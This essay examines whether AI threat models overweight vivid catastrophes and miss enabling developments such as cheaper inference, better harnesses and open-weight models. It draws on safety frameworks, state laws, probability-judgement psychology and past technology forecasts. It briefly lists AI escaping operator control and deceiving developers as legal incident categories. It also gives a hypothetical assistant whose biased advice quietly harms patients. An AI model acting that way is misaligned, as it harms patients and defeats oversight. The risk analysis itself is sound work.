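# Do AI threat models overweight vivid scenarios and miss enabling developments?

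## What the question means

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, try to anticipate how it could cause serious harm. Much of that planning centres on events that are easy to picture, such as a terrorist making a pathogen with a chatbot's help or an AI system escaping its operators' control. A common objection is that these events get attention because they are easy to picture, and that planners neglect duller changes through which much of the harm may come, such as AI getting cheaper to run, the software around it improving, more models becoming available for anyone to download, and more organisations connecting AI to their systems. The objection is testable, but it contains several claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

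### Threat models and scenario portfolios

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who or what causes it, by which steps, and under which conditions. The term comes from computer security, and its usage in AI is unsettled. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids it because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps it for cases with a deliberate adversary and calls the general activity risk modelling. *Threat Models (AI)*, a wiki page for AI safety researchers on the AI Alignment Forum, uses it more loosely for any story of how a risk plays out. The question has to be read in this looser sense because some of the harms in dispute have no attacker.

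A scenario in a threat model is one specific story of events. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to name the hazard that starts it, the conditions it needs, the events in between, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the harm at the end. A vivid scenario has a single recognisable event, concrete detail and an identifiable cause. Carefully written scenarios therefore tend to be vivid, whatever their probability.

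A scenario portfolio is the whole set of scenarios that an organisation or field uses to decide what to test for and guard against. Engineers have worked with such sets for decades. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk itself as a list of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

In this notation, sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. Critics of nuclear risk studies had complained that any list of scenarios is finite and that the danger lies in the ones the analysts never thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed adding an entry for "other" scenarios, whose probability analysts would have to defend like any other.

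A portfolio matters because it guides testing and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this process for cyberattacks, based on discussions among the Forum's members, which are AI developers. Planners typically begin with the most severe outcomes they can identify, for instance by studying past catastrophes or consulting experts. They write detailed scenarios and look for the steps at which an attacker would most need help. They then measure the model's uplift at those steps, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it, and focus safeguards on the same steps.

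Developers publish the outcome as a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks they test their models for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a threat model to set the threshold for each tracked area. If a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, the company does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach.

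The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives scenarios a similar role. Developers write scenarios for each risk they identify, use them to help estimate its probability and severity, and hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. A developer may skip independent evaluation of a new model if it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, and one of the three conditions for this is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. Developers won't design a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, and overlooking it can help a model qualify for the exemption from independent evaluation.

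California and New York have written some AI threat models into law. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in "a single incident". The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same casualty and damage figures and the same general categories, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

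### Diffuse harms and enabling developments

One complaint about such portfolios is that they leave out diffuse harm, which builds up from many small events with no single event that marks it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make this complaint in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis holds that attention to catastrophes and identifiable incidents leads people to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. For example, suppose a hospital's doctors consult an AI assistant about which patients to admit, and the assistant slightly underrates the severity of one group's symptoms. Each recommendation looks defensible, but after some years the hospital has turned away many people it should have treated.

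Li and colleagues offer three reasons why such harm is hard to see. It leaves no artifact, such as a dangerous answer, that someone can copy and inspect. Its causes are mixed with everything else in the users' lives or the institution's habits. Measuring it also requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a duration, which testing single answers does not. They don't rank these harms above existential threats or treat repeated use as harmful in itself, and they cite studies in which users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while after use. They argue from mechanisms and from the parallel with social media, which gives a reason to look for the harm but doesn't show how large it is.

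Older work on structural risk overlaps with this complaint. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that some dangers, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, fit neither misuse nor accident. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, looked beyond such immediate threats to how rapid AI integration affects whole social systems. Some writers go further and forecast a gradual catastrophe, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) considers rather unlikely.

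The other complaint concerns enabling developments, which cause no harm themselves but make many harms cheaper or easier to cause, or larger. Even someone who cares only about sudden catastrophe can make this complaint. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into the same hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom, and surgeons have to cancel operations. The attack is vivid because it has a date, victims and culprits, but its likelihood and severity depend on four things that seldom make headlines.

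The price of running the model decides how often the criminals can try. With a budget B, a cost c per attempt and a chance q that any one attempt succeeds, the probability of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(B/c)

In an invented example, criminals have $10,000 to spend, and each attempt costs $100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. They get 100 attempts, and P is about 10%. If the price of an attempt falls to $10, they get 1,000 attempts and P rises to about 63%, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. The formula treats attempts as independent. Touzet and colleagues point out that real attackers learn from their failures, in which case the formula understates the risk.

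The next factor is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A better harness raises q, the chance per attempt. Doubling q raises P in the cheap case from 63% to about 86%. The criminals may also prefer an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. The developer then can't watch their requests or close their account. Finally, if the hospital's booking system, laboratory and infusion pumps share a network, one break-in reaches all of them.

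In Kaplan and Garrick's notation, the scenario s stays the same, while price, harness and download raise its probability p and the connected systems raise its consequence x. A portfolio can therefore include the right scenario but assign it the wrong probability and consequence. These developments can also lower the risk, because the hospital's security staff can use cheap models to find and repair weaknesses, so the net effect should be measured case by case.

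A single document can do badly on one complaint and better on the other. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. By design, this criterion excludes harm that is both slow and reparable, and therefore most diffuse harm. Another criterion is that the outcome was not already achievable with older tools, at that scale, by that kind of actor or "for that cost", so the framework takes at least some account of price.

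The complaints overlap in one case. If attacks become cheap enough, a thousand small clinics may each lose a week's work without any single attack coming near the threshold in California's law. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to define cumulative uplift, spread across many novice attackers, as opposed to uplift that helps one actor carry out one large attack.

### Too much belief or too much effort

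People can overweight a scenario in belief, by overestimating its probability, or in effort, by giving it a larger share of tests and safeguards than is justified by its expected harm and the good that effort can do.

An organisation can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, while small AI-related failures kill 2,000 people every year. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year from the pandemic and 2,000 from the failures. But if a given sum could either halve the chance of the pandemic or prevent a tenth of the small failures, it would save an average of 500 lives a year when spent on the pandemic and 200 when spent on the failures. A planner who knows that the pandemic is improbable should still spend the money on preventing it. Kaplan and Garrick would add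 that averages hide the difference between a rare disaster and a steady trickle of losses, even when probability times damage is the same for both. OpenAI defends its high bar for severity by arguing that the worst risks should receive attention in proportion to their size.

A team can also overweight a scenario without holding a false belief about it. The team may agree that the scenario is unlikely and still spend most of its testing budget on it because a good test exists. Touzet and colleagues find that attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on which measurements are available than on any ranking of causal pathways.

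Enabling developments can likewise be common knowledge and still be missing from a threat model. The California legislature stated in its law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. It then applied the law's duties only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and left the rest to possible later legislation. The law provides for a yearly review of which developers and models count as "frontier", but not of the definition of catastrophic risk.

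The two halves of the objection can conflict. If planners have left falling prices and better harnesses out of their model of the hospital attack, they have probably set its probability too low. Their estimate would then underweight the vivid scenario, and correcting it would mean worrying about the attack more.

### Three tests of the charge

The most direct evidence would be biased judgement. The charge gains support if people who assess AI risks, experts included, rate a scenario as more likely only because it is more detailed or easier to recall. It loses support if their estimates agree with a sound independent benchmark. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert judgement, and found that their combined estimates broadly matched those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude.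 That counts against gross inflation, but a match this loose would treat estimates of 10% and 1% as consistent, and the paper notes that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The forecasters may also have absorbed the same stories as the experts.

Comparing documents can test the charge that portfolios omit enabling developments. The charge gains support if developers' frameworks and official lists have no place for price, harnesses, downloads or connected systems. Finding the words on a list would not be enough to refute it. The EU Code, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, names access to tools, scalability, release strategy and the vulnerability of the affected environment among its sources of risk. These cover most of the hospital example, though price is only implied. Evidence that such entries affect developers'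 assessments would count against the charge, for instance if a steep fall in price led a developer to redo its estimate. A good reason for the omission would also count against it, such as another body being better equipped to handle the problem. Outsiders can check this only in part, because developers withhold some detail for security. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommended that one developer publish more of its causal pathways.

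The remaining test is the record of actual harm. The charge looks strong if serious harm keeps arriving by routes that the portfolios left out, or if enabling developments drive it in ways the threat models ignored, and weak if harm comes mostly by the listed routes or the unlisted ones turn out to be minor. The absence of a predicted catastrophe is weak evidence that the threat models overweighted it, because an event with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a 95% chance of not happening in any given five years, and safeguards may have prevented it. The portfolios also partly determine which harms are recorded. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which the law defines in terms of catastrophic risk, stolen or altered models, loss of control and deception by the model. If a hospital wrongly turned patients away over several years, that would fit none of those categories,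 so its absence from the state's reports would not be evidence that it hadn't happened.

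## How vivid detail and missing branches distort probability judgements

Nobody can look up how often AI-assisted pandemics happen, so any estimate of their probability relies partly on judgement. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the early 1970s, mostly with questions about words, cars and fictional bank tellers. They found that the way a question describes an event affects how probable people think it is. People tend to overestimate the probability of the scenario they are shown and underestimate the probability of whatever it leaves out. These separate errors can have opposite implications for how worried an AI planner should be.

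### Ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. People can search their memory more easily for words that begin with K than for words with K as the third letter.

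In another experiment, people heard recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who said whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other participants wrote down as many names as they could remember. On average they recalled about 65% of the famous names (12.3 out of 19) but only 42% of the rest (8.4 out of 20).

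In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to real hazards by asking students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. Participants generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated some causes relative to others that were about as frequent. Emphysema killed somewhat more people than homicide (21,730 a year against 18,860), but participants put emphysema at 2,848 deaths and homicide at 5,582, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). The causes that people underestimated tended to be undramatic, to kill one person at a time and to be common in non-fatal form. Much diffuse harm from AI would fit that description, such as a hospital gradually coming to turn away the wrong patients.

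Newspapers had similar biases. People's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated closely with the number of those deaths reported in two American newspapers, even after controlling for the true frequency. Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers may follow their readers' beliefs as well as shape them.

There are no past AI takeovers to recall. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that people judge such one-off events by the stories they can construct, and that a single compelling scenario makes an event seem probable and other scenarios harder to imagine. They also suggested that people construct the simplest stories, in which many factors stay fixed. If that is right, someone imagining an AI-assisted attack would think about the attacker's plan but leave the price of AI, the available tools and the victim's network as they are today. This would help explain why threat models omit enabling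 developments, but Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 experiments did not test it.

Reliance on memory can also make people underrate a catastrophe. Both papers cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates of people who managed property on flood plains. These managers tended to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth worrying about, and found it hard to imagine a flood unlike any that had occurred. A planner who relies on remembered events would underrate an unprecedented AI disaster for the same reason, though years of reading about such disasters might lead a planner to overrate it.

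### Added detail

A combination of two events can't be more probable than either event alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often break this rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example concerns Linda, a fictional woman of 31 who is outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, though it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged each answer by how well it fitted Linda's description.

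Doctors made the same mistake about patients. In one problem, internists ranked how likely a woman with a blood clot in her lung was to have various symptoms. Across problems of this type, an average of 91% of them ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Nearly all of those the researchers asked said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms too, so misreading the question doesn't explain the result.

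The experiment closest to AI threat modelling took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Its 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters rated the more detailed scenario more than three times as likely, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

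Adding a cause is especially effective at making a scenario seem more likely. In another test, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a second, unrelated person. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate for the two together. A planner could make the same mistake by thinking about how likely an outbreak is once someone has released an engineered pathogen, and letting the answer influence their estimate for the whole plot.

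The correct calculation for a story with n steps is

P(story) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of a step if all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose an attacker's plan has eight steps, from obtaining a model to releasing a pathogen, and each has an 80% chance of success. The chance that the first three succeed is 51%, and the chance that all eight do is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Each step sounds likely, and each added detail makes the account more coherent and easier to believe, so a reader may well conclude that the whole story is likely. In Fischhoff's *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), fewer than half of the participants consistently gave a combination of three independent events a probability no higher than that of its least likely part, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated the combination.

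But 17% is the probability of one story, and the same harm could happen in other ways. If there are ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tversky and Kahneman noted that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A planner who considers only the eight-step story could therefore overestimate its probability and still underestimate the probability of the harm.

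The Istanbul result can also be read in two ways. *Burdensome Details*, an essay that discusses it, concludes that forecasters should cut a probability substantially when a prediction joins two details with an "and". This treats the longer question as misleading, but it may also have been informative. Some forecasters who saw only the short question may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and might have raised their estimate if they had, in which case the 0.14% estimate was too low. The essay suggests that these forecasters might have done better by thinking of reasons why relations could break down.

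The experiment shows that the two averages contradict each other, but not which to correct. Tversky and Kahneman described the underlying tendency as overestimating events that fit a mental picture, underestimating those that don't, or both. A planner should worry less if a detailed AI scenario has inflated their estimate, but more if their estimate for the general category was too low to begin with, including about routes that nobody has described.

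### Missing branches

Engineers often sort the ways a system can fail into a branching diagram called a fault tree. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1978 study *Fault Trees* tested whether people notice when such a diagram leaves out major branches. The full diagram of why a car might fail to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

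Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one missing three of the named branches. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. People who saw a shortened tree should therefore have moved the missing branches' share to "other", but they moved only a small part of it, as the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* show. The table also gives results for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

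| Who judged the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The "should have been" column comes from the estimates of comparable people who saw the full tree. People who saw a shortened tree gave most of the missing branches' probability to the branches that remained. Students with the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, and those with the first shortened tree blamed it for 43%. Because the shares had to add up to 100%, underrating the remainder meant overrating the listed causes. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. A team with an incomplete list of AI harms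 could give its listed scenarios too large a share of the risk and also underestimate the total.

By the figures above, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. Expertise seems to have helped, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. However, the groups were small, and the mechanics still gave "other" less than half of what it should have had.

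Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important ones. They found that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity about the branches can add to it. Kaplan and Garrick's entry for "other" scenarios therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because analysts are likely to set its probability too low.

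An enabling development, however, usually affects many branches at once rather than being a single missing branch. A closer parallel is an accident at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which Slovic and colleagues include among their examples of what experts overlook. The plant's designers meant its five emergency cooling systems to be independent, but the control cables ran close together, and one fire damaged all five. Slovic and colleagues also mention that people had long counted accidents to miners among the harms of coal power but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. Because these examples were chosen after the event, they show that experts can miss shared conditions and cumulative harm, but not how often this happens.

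### Spelling out a category

The fault-tree study also found that splitting a branch in two raised its judged importance. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account around effects of this kind. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and its alternative B is not is

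P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description into its parts usually increases its total support. Suppose a panel has to judge whether the next major AI-related disaster will be a cyberattack or something else, and each answer has a support of 4, in invented units. The panel gives a cyberattack a probability of 50%. If the question spells out "something else" as faulty medical advice, a power grid failure, or any other cause, and the support for these parts adds up to 8, the probability of a cyberattack falls to 4/12, or 33%. If the question instead spells out only the kinds of cyberattack, and this raises their support to 8, the probability rises to 67%. In both cases the panel has no new evidence and has only been reminded of possibilities it might have thought of anyway.

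The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. But the theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed extending the theory to account for them.

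The layout of an AI developer's risk list therefore matters. A list that splits biological attacks into five detailed scenarios and covers slow institutional harm in one line will tend to make the attacks seem more probable than a list that does the opposite. Both layouts influence readers' estimates, and the theory provides no rule for how finely to divide each category.

### Vivid style

A story can also be vivid in style, with a named victim, a photograph or shocking words, while describing the same events as a plain one. This does not reliably make it more convincing, though many people assume it does. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, noted that vividness had sometimes increased persuasion, sometimes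 reduced it and sometimes made no difference. Their own experiments supported the view that the effect depends on how favourable the information in a person's mind is.

A later meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), found more support for an effect of vividness. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages had an average effect of d = 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions to act, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 puts the average person in the vivid group above about 62% of those in the plain group. The true effect may be smaller, because the meta-analysis left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate its size. These effects are also on attitudes and intentions rather than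 probability judgements, and someone can feel more strongly about a risk without thinking it more likely.

The same limitation applies to the one experiment here that used AI risks. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of 1,794 members of the public in the United States, Britain and Australia, which Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each participant read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories focused on an individual victim, and half gave statistics about the scale of the same problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

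All the stories raised concern, but those with an individual victim raised it by 0.06 points more than the statistical versions (b = −0.06, standard error 0.03, p = 0.016; the minus sign means less concern after the statistical version). The write-up doesn't give the length of the rating scale, but 0.06 points would be small on any ordinary one. How vivid readers found the stories statistically accounted for most of the difference. One figure caption describes the stories with individual victims as less vivid, which contradicts both the text and the analysis.

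The study measured concern, not perceived probability, so it can't show that vivid stories distort probability estimates. It also doesn't show that vividness favours catastrophes over everyday harms. The most compelling story involved a nerve agent designed by AI, but the stories about everyday harms also included individual victims. A writer could make diffuse harm vivid by describing one patient whom a hospital wrongly sent home.

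Taylor and Thompson's sceptical conclusion doesn't weaken the findings about added detail and missing branches, because those depend on what a description includes. The forecasters in Istanbul read short, dry questions, and the fault tree was a diagram about cars. The evidence therefore better supports an objection to how specific AI threat scenarios are than one to how dramatic they are.

### Whether specialists make the same errors

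The conjunction fallacy becomes much less common when people estimate numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students committed the fallacy by giving a higher figure for the second question. When the students were told that the survey covered 100 men and were asked how many men fit each description, 25% did so. Only 11% did so when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

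The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many biases can disappear when questions use frequencies. Collins reviews his dispute with Kahneman and Tversky in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The effects that support theory describes are also weaker for frequencies. A planner can use frequencies for attempted break-ins, which happen often enough to count, but less easily for an AI takeover, which has never happened.

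Training helps in some conditions. When the two statements about Linda appeared together on a rating scale, 82% of undergraduates made the error, but only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did. But when the statements were part of a longer list, doctoral students in decision science did hardly better than beginners. The longer list may be closer to real work, because planners seldom see a scenario next to the same scenario with one detail removed.

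Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their error rates don't show how common such errors are in practice. A team that writes AI threat models has some protection because it has more time than someone filling in a questionnaire and can split a story into steps and calculate. None of these experiments tested such a team. The doctors, forecasters and mechanics are the nearest substitutes, and their results are a reason to expect the errors to persist in a weaker form.

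Even a weaker effect could be hard to detect. The two averages in Istanbul differed by a factor of about 3.4. AI risk experts' estimates roughly match those of forecasting platforms, but that does not rule out a distortion of this size. Such a distortion could reverse the order of two risks that planners consider comparable, though it would not turn a negligible risk into a leading one.

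## What past forecasts got right and what they missed

Old forecasts offer a different kind of evidence from experiments. Forecasters spent months or years thinking about real technologies, and the dates they wrote about have passed, so anyone can now check which predictions came true. Checking what they failed to predict is harder, but it matters more for the charge that threat models omit enabling developments.

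### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to futurology, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred areas in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) in which technical innovation would "almost certainly occur" by the end of the century. They wanted each item to be important enough to make a significant change by itself, but it didn't have to be spectacular. Their criteria also covered enabling developments, since an item could qualify by becoming ubiquitous, by raising productivity, or by "enabling a large number of different things to be done".

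Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list after the deadline. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, a strict rule under which seven ratings of 2 and one of 3 would fail. About 45% of the forecasts passed.

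Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. For a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or a probability of about 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put each of the hundred innovations on the first list above 83%, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He cautions that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and that it's hard to say how difficult they were because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same items.

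The four forecasts with the best ratings were:

- inexpensive high-capacity communication, worldwide and local, perhaps using satellites, lasers and "light pipes"
- pervasive business use of computers
- direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers
- multiple applications for lasers.

The four with the worst ratings were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

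Most of the failed forecasts are easy to picture, as critics of vivid scenarios would expect. But the successful ones don't fit the common claim that forecasters overlook infrastructure. Two futurologists who were drawn to spectacular predictions foresaw cheap, high-capacity communication 33 years ahead, and it has made many other things possible, both good and bad.

Being dull didn't make a forecast reliable, however. Albright sorted the hundred items into nine fields. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but half or fewer in every other field, including materials, and infrastructure and transportation. He attributes the difference to computing and communication technology already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Better performance made more complex applications possible. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the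 trend going. If he is right, an enabling development is easiest to foresee when it follows a long trend that someone is measuring, as the price of using AI now does.

Even in their best field, Kahn and Wiener got the direction of the price trend right but underestimated how far it would go and what would follow from it. The economist John Kay points out that they missed miniaturisation, and processing so cheap that people would own computers instead of using a terminal connected to a huge central one. That is a little harsh, because their list includes home computers to "run" the household and perhaps two-way pocket phones. But it also includes homes and businesses renting metered time on shared computers.

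The list also includes one diffuse harm. Item 32 covers changes to the overall environment, and its examples include radioactivity from nuclear explosions and the growing amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate change therefore counts as included, though only in a few words in a parenthesis.

Extrapolating trends can also fail. At a meeting recorded in *Toward the Year 2000*, Roger Revelle recalled an official forecast from 1935 that the American population would be 165 million by 1990. It was already 190 million in 1965. The man who organised the forecast had said that it would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but everyone ignored that condition.

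More recently, the programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists. One of them, Ray Kurzweil, relied heavily on exponential trends. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the gain at the time at "almost a half a year every year", but it was about 0.3 years worldwide and about 0.2 in the United States. Hit rates can depend as much on the scorer as on the forecaster. Luu judged only 7% of a list of Kurzweil's predictions correct, while an admirer had cited the same list as evidence of 86% accuracy.

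### What the larger sets of forecasts add

Two larger studies reached very different overall figures. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted 20 years ahead could come up to six years early or late. By that standard, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener got 12 out of 32 right, slightly above average.

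Success seemed to depend partly on method. Extrapolating numerical trends succeeded in 48% of cases, gaming and scenarios in 30%, and asking experts in 16%. Trend extrapolation's lead over the other two was larger than chance would easily explain. However, the comparison is limited as evidence against scenario planning. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single study published in 1964, and half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Population changes slowly, so the success of trend extrapolation may be due more to the subject than to the method. Scenario writers also don't always intend their stories as predictions.

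Mullins's main reassuring finding, that every forecasting method beats guessing, is poorly supported. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and tested whether each method did clearly worse. None did, so she concluded that all of them were better than guessing. But the test doesn't show that they were, and expert forecasts scored below 21%.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a more favourable conclusion about forecast accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from four non-fiction sources and a novel, all from 1991 to 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for partial success. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and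 vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had also found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others.

Much of the gap between 35% and 76% comes from how the studies chose and scored forecasts. Mullins required the right date, and a fifth of her forecasts were about the economy, where only 18% succeeded. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if any developed country had built and tested the technology, put it on sale or fielded it experimentally by 2020, however early it had appeared. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to judge. Their standard makes sense for an army deciding what research to fund, but someone estimating harm needs to know more than whether a prototype works, because the damage depends on how many people can afford the technology and what they connect it to.

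None of these studies counted the important developments that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than any problem with their scoring, and say that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears. The hit rates show that futurists predicted many things that didn't happen, but not whether the developments they missed were mostly enabling ones.

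Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Luu disagrees about expertise because the most accurate predictors he found knew their subjects deeply. But he chose them from memory because he already thought they had done well, so his evidence on this point is weaker than Wise's.

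If Wise's result still holds, it applies directly to AI threat models, which are largely predictions of effects. A planner might foresee cheap models and good harnesses and still be wrong about who will use them and for what. The history of the shipping container is a detailed example.

### The shipping container

In April 1956 a converted tanker called the *Ideal-X* carried 58 metal boxes from Newark to Houston. The idea came from Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company and wanted to move goods from factory to customer without unpacking them on the way. At the time, dockers loaded barrels, sacks and crates piece by piece. According to the New York Review of Books, loading a medium-sized ship this way cost $5.83 per ton, about 37 times the 15.8 cents per ton for the *Ideal-X*.

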